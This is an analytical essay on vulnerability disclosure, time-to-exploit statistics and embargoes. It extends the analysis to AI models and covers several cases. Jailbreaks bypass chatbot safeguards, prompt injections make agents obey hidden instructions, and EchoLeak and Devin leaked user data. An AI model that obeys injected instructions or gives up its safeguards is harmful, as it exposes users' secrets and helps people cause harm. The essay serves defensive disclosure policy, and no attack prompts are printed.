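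A 2024 experiment gives some idea of how much a hint helps attackers. Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 known flaws, as Madhavapeddy recounts. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of the flaw and one (7%) when it did not. Those figures are long out of date. Current models find many flaws without help, so a hint probably now matters less for whether they succeed and more for how much time and money they need.

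Sometimes a hint shows only that a particular change deserves attention. Brad Spengler, the researcher who drew attention to the Dirty Frag fix, just posted a link to it without comment. He often does this, and according to jericho.blog it typically means the change repairs a security flaw. The link contained only public information, but it directed attention to one change in a very long list.

### Time-to-exploit

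The best-known statistic on how fast attackers move is time-to-exploit, the time from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. It comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The average was around 63 days in 2018–19, according to Madhavapeddy, and fell below zero in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that on average the first attack came a week before the fix.

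The average combines attacks that begin after a fix is released with zero-day attacks, which begin before it and pull the average down. Somebody who attacks a flaw a week before the fix comes out cannot have learned of it from the fix, so the average does not prove that attackers now turn fixes into attacks instantly.

For example, imagine ten flaws that attackers exploited in one year. They attacked seven of them five days after the fix and the other three 35 days before it. The average is

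(7 × 5 − 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days

even though most of the attacks came after the fix and the median is plus five days. If there had been five zero-days instead of three, the average would have fallen to −15 without any attacker working faster. The drop from 63 days to −7 could therefore reflect quicker reading of fixes, more zero-days or both.

The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody is known to have attacked, which is nearly all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year. It is therefore usually not too late for an administrator to install a fix, even though the average time-to-exploit is −7 days.

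Mandiant's figure is not much evidence about AI either. Kutscher blames most successful break-ins on basic human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Other measurements start and stop the clock at different points:

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, average | Fix released | First known attack | About 63 days in 2018–19, −7 days in 2025 |
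| Rapid7, average | Flaw published | CISA lists it as exploited | From 61 days to 28.5 |
| Rapid7, median | Flaw published | CISA lists it as exploited | From 8.5 days to 5 |
| marimo, a programming tool | Advisory published | First attempted attack | 9 hours |
| Langflow, a tool for building AI applications | Advisory published | First attack | 20 hours |
| cohttp | Fix visible in public code | First probes | About 10 minutes |
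| React | Anand starts work on the fix | His attack works | 30 minutes |

The two Rapid7 rows describe the same events. The average is several times the median because a few flaws go unattacked for a long time before somebody uses them. Both figures also include the time CISA took to notice the attacks. The last four rows are single cases that people wrote about because they were fast. The marimo attack, for example, happened without any public example code to copy. These cases show what is possible, but not what usually happens.

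Silvanovich nevertheless recommends planning for the worst case. She calls zero time between patch and exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. This seems a sensible rule for planning, since a vendor can't know which of its fixes somebody will turn into an attack. But it would be a poor estimate of how soon attackers will reach an average user.

### Why users get fixes late

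Attackers only need to read a fix, while defenders have to test it, deliver it and get it running. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that a vendor that knows it has an urgent problem can usually confirm the flaw and write the repair quickly, and that most of the delay comes from testing and delivery.

A bad update can "brick" a phone, leaving it unable to work or to receive another update, so the owner has to send it back. Vendors guard against this by releasing updates to a few users first and watching for trouble. Everyone else has to wait for the fix, even though attackers could already use it to find the flaw. Many devices also check for updates only at set intervals, so some can't get the fix until nearly a full interval after its release. Some mobile updates need approval from phone networks, though emergencies are usually exempt. Some fixes also take effect only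 after a restart, which users put off.

Organisations that run the software add their own delays. If fixes come out at random times, a company that installs updates on one fixed day every 30 days takes 15 days on average to install a fix. The chance that its patch day falls within nine hours after a given fix is 9 in 720, or one in 80. So if all of marimo's users had followed that routine, and the fix had come out with the advisory, about 79 in 80 would still have been exposed at the first attempted attack. Not all of them would have been harmed, because a first attack does not hit every user at once. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but only if it knows which ones are urgent.

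That information is also arriving more slowly. Many companies use scanning tools that look for flaws by their CVE number, the standard public identifier. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, and about three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to issue rclone's CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood publishes fixes before the number arrives. An attacker reading the code doesn't need the number, but a scanning tool may not alert anyone until it is issued.

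### Warning people without naming the flaw

There are several forms of partial notice between total secrecy and full publication. For example, Google's Chrome team publishes the fix for a flaw but may restrict the details until most users have the fix, as SC Media's *Actively exploited Google Chrome zero-days receive emergency fixes* describes. Restricting the details helps less if attackers can work them out from the fix.

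In 2025 Project Zero began giving earlier notice by announcing that it had sent a vendor a report, with the product's name and the relevant dates but without technical details. Companies that build the vendor's code into their own products can then prepare to pass on a fix. Attackers also learn which product has a serious flaw, that an embargo has begun and when it should end. The product's name is little help in finding a flaw in something as large as Windows, but for a small library it might be most of what an AI agent needs.

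Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has gone further by handling flaws of low and medium severity entirely in public since 26 October. Only high and critical ones are kept private. The project was receiving about ten security reports a day when its lead developer announced the change, in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It also labels the public fixes as security fixes, whereas Linux kernel developers leave the label off. The labels make it easier for both defenders and attackers to find the fixes that matter, and the project accepts this only for flaws that could do limited damage.

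Whether a warning does more good than harm depends largely on how many people can act on it. Let p be the chance that attackers exploit a flaw if nobody gives a warning, and q the higher chance once a warning has given them a hint. Suppose that a share s of users can protect themselves after the warning, nobody can without it, and all users have the same amount to lose. The warning then reduces the expected harm if

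(1 − s) × q < p

or, rearranged, if s is greater than 1 − p/q.

If the hint doubles the chance of an attack, the warning is worthwhile when more than half of users can protect themselves. The GPT-4 agent's success rate was 1 in 15 without a description and 13 in 15 with one. At those rates, more than 92% of users would have to be able to protect themselves. A warning vague enough to be safe may also fail this test, because almost no users can protect themselves if they don't know what to protect. If attackers are already using the flaw against everyone they can reach, a warning barely raises the chance of an attack, so almost any useful one helps.

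In a comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a reader named Clive Robinson argued that a safe warning would be too close to meaningless to be worth issuing. He thought even a private warning to the developers could alert attackers, because outsiders would see the developers suddenly change what they were working on. He may be right about small open-source projects, where everyone can see who is working on what. But he assumes that defenders need the same information as attackers, and sometimes they don't. For example, an administrator can follow the instruction "Install Tuesday's update as soon as it appears" without knowing anything about the flaw.

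### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A much larger case of partial notice began on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

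Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and say the new post-quantum standards do not have them.

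By then, outsiders had already made a detailed guess. On the day the NSA issued its new instructions, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared them with the earlier ones in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521". Elliptic curves are the basis of much of the encryption on the web, and the number in a curve's name is its size in bits. The instruction covered P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The NSA did not tell operators to look for RSA, an older method, and accepted it as a stopgap. It also mentioned no progress on quantum computers. Valsorda inferred that somebody had found a way for ordinary computers to break or seriously weaken 256-bit curves.

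The security researcher Steven Bellovin read the instructions much the same way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The agencies and companies have not confirmed any of this. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), Prince later retreated from this and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

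If Valsorda is right, the notice revealed the target within hours. It still revealed much less than the hint about cohttp. An attacker who knows that P-256 is weak still has to find the weakness, which mathematicians had missed for decades and which the companies found with models that nobody else can use. The attacker mainly learns that a weakness exists, which could matter to a government or a rival AI laboratory deciding where to spend a large computing budget. The two companies found their weaknesses separately within months, so a third discovery is plausible, and they point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research.

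Defenders were also unusually well placed to act on a vague warning. The first post-quantum standards came out in 2024, and the replacement is the same whichever of the older algorithms is weak, so a company could start moving without knowing the secret. But it couldn't tell how urgent the move was or which systems to move first. The NSA named larger RSA keys and the P-384 curve as temporary alternatives for organisations that can't switch everything at once.

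Waiting is risky in this case even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a method. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning about this. Changing the encryption later doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. How much this matters depends on how long the secrets need to last. Bellovin doesn't much mind who can read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years, but he says the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for at least that long.

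The vagueness also caused problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the people who knew the facts were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, while the public had to piece together hints. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page. Soghoian feared that upgrades like those for Y2K, but rushed through without the years of planning and testing, could knock important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

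Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that people speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low. Tsai relays a report that, within hours of the government's warning, 50 bitcoins were moved to a more secure type of address from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year. If the owners were reacting to the warning, at least some people were able to use it even though it gave no specifics.

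There was a good case for withholding the methods, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms was weak after 2 December, because the people most able to exploit the names were also the most able to guess them from the NSA's list, as Valsorda did. An ordinary administrator was more likely to see Prince's first message and worry about everything. This argument depends on Valsorda having guessed correctly. If he was wrong, the secrecy may have misled some attackers as well as many defenders.

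### Protection before a fix

A warning is more useful if people can protect themselves while they wait for a fix. Silvanovich's post on emergency patching recommends that vendors build in a protection beforehand. The simplest is a feature flag, a setting that the vendor can change from its own server. In 2019, Apple used one to switch off group calls in FaceTime, its video-calling app, while it fixed a flaw that let callers eavesdrop.

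A vendor can switch off a function quickly with a flag because it sends out only a tiny amount of data, not new code, and can test the program without the function long before any emergency. But users lose the function, which is a nuisance for group video calls and could be dangerous for a hospital's network connection.

Some vendors reduce this drawback by including a substitute. Several can switch off one audio or video decoder and use another. Meta built two versions of its video-conferencing library into the same program, so it can move users back to the old version if the new one has problems. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could go further and include two different libraries that do the same job, since they are unlikely to share a flaw. The vendor would then have to test and maintain both, and the second library may have other flaws.

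Switching off a function can also give attackers a hint, since anyone who notices that group calls have stopped working can guess which part of the program has the flaw. The hint matters less than one from a published fix, because the change that reveals the flaw also protects everyone who receives it. Users remain exposed if their devices are offline or their copy of the program ignores the flag.

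Most open-source projects can't do any of this centrally. Madhavapeddy points out that Google can deliver small updates straight to people's browsers, while the developers of OCaml don't control the computers that run their software. After Dirty Frag and an earlier Linux flaw, Copy Fail, one of the kernel's maintainers proposed a kill switch that would temporarily disable parts of the system. Le Monde Informatique's *Polémique autour d'un kill switch pour le noyau Linux* describes the dispute that followed. Another option is virtual patching, in which a company that handles a website's traffic blocks requests that look like the attack before they reach the server. This requires no change to the software, but an attacker may find a form of the request that the filter doesn't recognise.

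Vendors sometimes switch off a vulnerable component permanently. In October 2025 Microsoft removed the driver for Agere modems from Windows because attackers were already exploiting a flaw in it. Action1, which sells patching software, took the removal as a sign that Microsoft could not repair the driver without breaking it, in its summary *Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025). The update protected everyone who installed it from the flaw, but anyone who still depended on one of those modems had to replace it.

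## Embargoes on flaws in AI models

PHP's users went two months without a warning, but they then got a version that fixed the flaws. Embargoes are harder to justify for flaws in an AI model, because those flaws may never be fixed.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections cause most of the difficulty. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets around a model's safeguards to obtain help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and that the model obeys as if its user had given it. The victim is usually the user. Prompt injections are especially dangerous in AI agents, which can open files, run programs and send messages by themselves.

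AI products also contain ordinary programming errors, such as a missing permission check, and the usual rules for software suit those well enough.

### Four disclosures from 2025

| Case | Developer told | Fixed | Details published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of ChatGPT | 16 December 2024 | By 30 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 45 days |
| Two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | No dates given | 25 April 2025 | 17 to 50 days |
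| EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About five months |
| Flaws in Devin, a coding agent | 6 April 2025 | No answer from the developer | August 2025 | Over 120 days |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant for office documents and email, is the closest to a normal software embargo. It could have let an attacker extract private data without the user clicking on anything. The security company Aim found the flaw in January and reported it promptly. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready by April but delayed it when its engineers found more flaws in May. Information Security Buzz dates the final fix to May. Aim waited for the fix before publishing the details, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit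 targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. A strict 90-day deadline would have run out by 1 May at the latest, probably before the fix.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger told Cognition, the developer of the AI agent Devin, about several ways the agent could leak a user's secrets. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but then did not answer his questions about a fix. After more than 120 days, he published the flaws in *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* on his blog, Embrace the Red. This was one of 29 posts he wrote that August about flaws in AI tools. Developers had already fixed some of those flaws.

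CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, handled both jailbreak cases. One concerned only OpenAI, which had "mitigated" the problem by publication, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The other involved most of the large chatbot developers. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that five companies heard about it on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The first five therefore had 50 days before publication, and X had 17.

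Four cases cannot show how AI disclosure usually goes, particularly since nobody hears about reports that researchers never publish. But the cases are useful for testing how far the comparison with software holds.

### Whether there is a definite flaw

If a program lacks a check, everyone who runs the same version has the same problem. A flaw in a model can be less consistent, since the model may refuse a request nine times and grant it on the tenth. CERT/CC's staff reproduced the ChatGPT jailbreak several times in a row, but it worked better with some versions of the request than with others.

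Companies also disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten companies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them.

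Companies most often excluded AI flaws because the reporter could not show a real effect on security (eight companies) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies complained of results that nobody could reproduce reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Whether a flaw affects other users is a reasonable test for ordinary software, where the worry is that one person can break into another's account. The test is less convincing for a chatbot, because someone who gets instructions for making a weapon can harm people who have never used the chatbot.

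AI companies' attitudes to reports of safeguard bypasses have changed somewhat. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative (2023), which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, reported a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing the subjects of a picture. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope the same day. By September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had bounty programmes that paid for safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

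A company that rejects a report as out of scope has little standing to ask the reporter to keep quiet about it. It is also unclear what an embargo would keep secret. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that the general weaknesses of AI models are already public and affect virtually every model. They therefore think reports should focus on which weaknesses attackers are actually using. An embargo on a jailbreak can hide a particular wording that works, but not the fact that models can be jailbroken. The wording is still useful to an attacker who lacks the skill to find another.

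### One developer or all of them

The jailbreaks of March 2025 worked on rival chatbots with nearly identical wording. CERT/CC took this as a sign that many AI systems share a weakness. The nearest equivalent in software is a flaw in a communications protocol.

However, companies that share a protocol can usually agree on what a correct implementation would do. Chatbot developers have different rules about what to refuse and different ways of enforcing them, so they have no common fix to wait for. CERT/CC's record of the case shows how unclear the result can be. It names DeepSeek's chatbot among those affected by both jailbreaks, but also lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of them. In its statement, DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the architecture. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services,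 yet it recorded no statement from the other six companies on its list. The list does not include Microsoft, although its Copilot was among the affected products.

It can also be unclear who should fix a flaw in a single model. Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model, training it further for a particular job. Bieringer and colleagues mention medical tools built on Meta's open-weight Llama models. If such a tool malfunctions, the cause may be Meta's weights, the medical company's training data or the code around them, and it may be impossible to prove which. Each company can then plausibly say that the flaw is someone else's. Bieringer and colleagues suggest recording the exact version of every model and dataset in a product, so that a warning about one of them can at least reach the companies that used it.

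### Getting a report to the right people

The person who finds a shared flaw often has to contact every developer separately. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads work on AI security incidents at CERT/CC's parent institute, says that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported and that people who do report a flaw often tell only one vendor. A 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI led to a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, McIlvenny and others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing reports. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, took part and has campaigned for stronger legal protection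 for independent researchers.

FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, but there was little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. A recipient needs to know this before proposing an embargo.

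FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal, so FLARE-AI directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities. Everyone else fills in 6 to 30 fields. The website then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. Reporters can download the report and handle it themselves, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff can contact other affected companies and issue a CVE number.

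This would have helped the two people who reported the jailbreaks of March 2025, but it also spreads a secret to more companies, any of which might leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, although every recipient will have one. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. The testing so far consisted mainly of asking experts for comments and having researchers report flaws they had already found.

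Getting ten companies to receive a report is also easier than getting them to agree on a date. CERT/CC has a formal model of that problem, called Vultron. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, describes each case with three linked processes. One tracks how each participant is handling the report, for example whether they have judged it valid and decided to work on it. Another tracks the embargo, which is common to everyone and can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over. The third records which of six events have happened:

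- the vendor learns of the flaw (V)
- a fix is ready (F)
- the fix is in place on the vulnerable systems (D)
- the public learns of the flaw (P)
- someone publishes an exploit (X)
- someone observes an attack (A)

The processes affect one another. For example, participants must not agree to a new embargo once P, X or A has happened. An embargo needs a definite end date, should involve as few people as possible and must not delay publication indefinitely. Any participant may leave an embargo, though the others can remember this next time. Householder also advises vendors to accept the reporter's first proposal and then ask for more time, because even a short embargo is better than none.

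Vultron was designed for software vulnerabilities, and two parts of it fit jailbreaks poorly. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, so public awareness (P) and a public exploit (X) may come before any developer has received a report. Fix readiness (F) is also ambiguous, because in Vultron a fix is either ready or not, but a developer can make a jailbreak work less often without ever stopping it completely.

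### What a fix achieves

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. CSET was writing about machine learning in general, but chatbots have the same problem. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous request about chemistry would probably also block some students' homework questions.

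The value of an incomplete fix depends on how often an attacker can try. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, before a fix | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1%, after a fix | 1% | 10% | 63% |
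| 0.1%, after a better fix | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In this invented example, the fix cuts the attack's success rate from 50% to 1%. That may look like a large improvement to the developer, but an attacker who needs only one answer and can automate the requests will still probably get it within a hundred attempts.

A company that hosts its model can limit repeated attempts because it sees them. For example, it might suspend an account after twenty suspicious requests. If each request had a 1% chance of success, this would reduce the attacker's overall chance to 18%. Prompt injections are harder to limit this way. An attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people who use AI assistants makes only one attempt on each person, and a 1% success rate still gives about 100 victims.

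An embargo on a flaw that has been only partly fixed has no natural end. A software vendor can promise to publish when the fix is ready, but a model developer can only choose an attack success rate that it considers low enough, and it has an interest in choosing one it can reach.

### The patch gap for hosted and open-weight models

AI's biggest advantage over ordinary software is that some fixes reach users faster. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak this way. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that customers did not have to do anything. No customer was still waiting to install the fix when Aim published the details in June.

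With installed software, the best realistic order is usually that the vendor learns of the flaw (V), the vendor has a fix ready (F), the public learns of the flaw (P), and users install the fix (D), because users have to hear about a fix before they can install it. A hosted service can deploy the fix before the public learns of the flaw (V, F, D, P), which is the order Householder ranks highest. Householder called this "a rare engineering feat" for software vendors, but it can be routine for hosted models. Software vendors usually withhold technical details after a fix to give users time to install it, a reason that doesn't apply to hosted models. The details may still need to stay secret if the fix is incomplete or if the same attack works on another company's model.

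A fix doesn't always reach every user of a model at once. A developer may offer several versions of the model through its own website, an API and other companies' products, and a fix to the filters on the main website might miss customers who reach the model another way. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version and route someone reporting a flaw used, because Claude, for instance, comes in many versions and is also built into programs such as the code editor Cursor.

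By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot change or recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

| | Who applies a fix | Patch gap for a prompt injection | Patch gap for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Open-weight model | Everyone who has a copy | Until each user switches, possibly never | Never closes for someone who wants to misuse the model |

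For prompt injection, an open-weight model resembles ordinary software. Suppose 60% of the companies that use a model in their agents switch to a corrected version within a month. The other 40% are still exposed, but they have a good reason to switch, and a warning may persuade them. Switching takes more work for companies that have fine-tuned the model, since they may need to repeat their training and tests on the new version, and some small projects will never do so.

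For a jailbreak, the share of users who switch to the fixed version hardly matters, because an attacker can keep using an old copy even if 99% of users update. The attacker may not even need the jailbreak, since anyone who has the weights can also try to train the safeguards out of the model.

Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore does little to protect an open-weight model. Secrecy may still be justified if the same wording also works on hosted models, whose developers can respond. The embargo should then last only as long as those developers need, because some copies of the open-weight model will never be fixed. Companies that run open-weight models for other people can respond more effectively than the models' developers, since they can add filters or switch all their customers to a new version.

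### Checking that a fix works

Outsiders can often check a software fix by comparing two versions of the program, but with hosted models they usually have nothing to compare. The public record of EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has only a dash where the affected version number would normally appear. Customers have to trust Microsoft that the service has changed since Aim tested it.

The alternative is to try the attack again, but a few failures are weak evidence that the flaw has been fixed. If an attack still works 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that twenty attempts will all fail. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, and for 0.1% almost 3,000. Those figures also apply only to the exact wording tested, and a developer may have blocked that wording without blocking close variants. CERT/CC's note on the ChatGPT jailbreak reports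 successful tests of the attack, but no tests of OpenAI's mitigation.

Someone who sends a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests looks a lot like an attacker and may lose their account or face legal action. Independent checks therefore depend on the developer's permission. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause, which promises researchers some protection from legal action, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

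Open-weight models are much easier to test than hosted ones because anyone can download the old and new versions and check whether a fix works, as often as they like. Attackers can do the same without anyone noticing, and no one can make users switch to the fixed version. The developer of a hosted model can usually move all users to the fixed version, but it is harder for outsiders to check that the fix works.

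Bieringer and colleagues suggest a partial solution for developers who want to keep the details of their models private. The developer could identify the underlying cause of an incident and demonstrate it on a different, public model. Other developers could then check their own models without seeing the private one. But this depends on finding the right cause, which the researchers consider hard and sometimes impossible.

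### Publishing early or holding back

Rehberger used his month of posts to put pressure on vendors. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he said he wanted to hold unresponsive vendors to account and argued that AI companies need to assess and fix flaws faster. CERT/CC's guide likewise says that nobody has to wait indefinitely for a vendor that is making no progress. Publishing the details also helps attackers who might otherwise not have found the flaws, but this is a weaker objection for Devin than for PHP, because few companies depend on a coding agent as heavily as websites depend on PHP. Customers could keep secrets away from Devin or stop using it for a while, provided that somebody told them there was a reason to.

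Publication also lets developers learn from one another's mistakes. This may be more valuable for AI than for software because so many AI products have the same weakness. By mid-August 2025 Rehberger's series had covered ten tools, and Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, noted that all of them were vulnerable to classic prompt injection almost three years after people started discussing it. Open discussion evidently hadn't solved the problem, but secrecy would hardly have solved it either, and a company that has read about other agents' failures can at least limit what its own agent is allowed to do.

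Some researchers need legal protection from the companies they report to. Guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that researchers be able to report flaws without fear of undue legal action. Without that assurance, a researcher may prefer to post a jailbreak anonymously or tell nobody. This risk is a strong argument for clear rules and safe harbour but a weak one for early publication, because a company can promise not to sue and still ask researchers to wait 45 days before publishing.

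The main argument for delaying publication of a jailbreak is that attackers may still be able to use it after developers respond. If a fix only makes the jailbreak succeed less often, the published wording may still work occasionally for months. It may also work on models whose developers have never heard of it. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. Their questions for further research included how to handle attacks that transfer between models and how public the programmes should be.

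If a jailbreak also works on other developers' models, that is a good reason to tell those developers before publishing, as CERT/CC did. It doesn't justify an open-ended delay, especially since others may find the same jailbreak in the meantime. The lack of a complete fix is an even weaker reason to keep waiting, because more time may not produce one. An embargo on a jailbreak is easiest to defend when it lasts a few weeks and developers use that time to reduce the jailbreak's success rate, warn the companies that use their models and set up monitoring. For a prompt injection in a hosted agent, the developer can often block the specific route by which data escapes, so waiting for the fix makes more sense, with a deadline in case the developer stops responding.

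A reporter can also publish some details of a flaw and withhold others. The affected products, the dates and the attack's success rate before and after the fix are useful to customers but give attackers little help. The exact wording of the prompt is more dangerous, but developers need it to test and train their models. Bieringer and colleagues propose collecting harmful prompts and releasing them in batches, so that developers share the work of collecting them and have time to prepare. But if the batches are public, an attacker can try every prompt on old copies of open-weight models and on any hosted model whose developer hasn't yet fixed the flaws.

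## Staged release as a head start for defenders

A developer that worries about what attackers could do with a model can hold back the model itself through a staged release. If the first users include the people who maintain important software, they can use the model to find and fix flaws while attackers have nothing as good. This period is the defenders' head start, and it protects users from a particular flaw if

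f + r + i < h

Here f is the time from the defenders' first access to the discovery of the flaw, r is the time the vendor takes to repair it, and i is the time users take to install the repair. The head start, h, runs from the defenders' first access until attackers get a comparable capability.

An attacker's model is "comparable" if it is good enough to find or exploit that flaw, even if it doesn't match the defenders' model on every test, so h is shorter for an easy flaw than for a hard one. Installation times also differ, so the same repair can reach a bank in time and a school too late. Missing the deadline doesn't guarantee an attack, since somebody still has to choose that flaw and that victim.

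### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of staged release. GPT-2 continued any passage of text that the user supplied. On 14 February OpenAI described the model but released only the smallest of its four sizes, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The next two sizes followed in May and August, and the largest on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had trained their own full-size version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released it on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement.

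The benefit of those 189 days is unclear. Nobody had a flaw to repair, so r and i had no clear meaning. OpenAI and its research partners spent the time studying possible misuse and building programs to detect machine-written text. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which is consistent with either a successful delay or a model that was never very dangerous. The episode is more informative about h, since two people with a modest budget, working from a published description, needed about six months.

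### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A head start is much more useful against software flaws, which defenders can repair, than against threats they can't fix. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that defenders can use a flaw-finding model to patch software almost as easily as attackers can use it to break in. Other dangerous abilities may need a different approach.

The main test of staged release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4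 million to open-source security groups.

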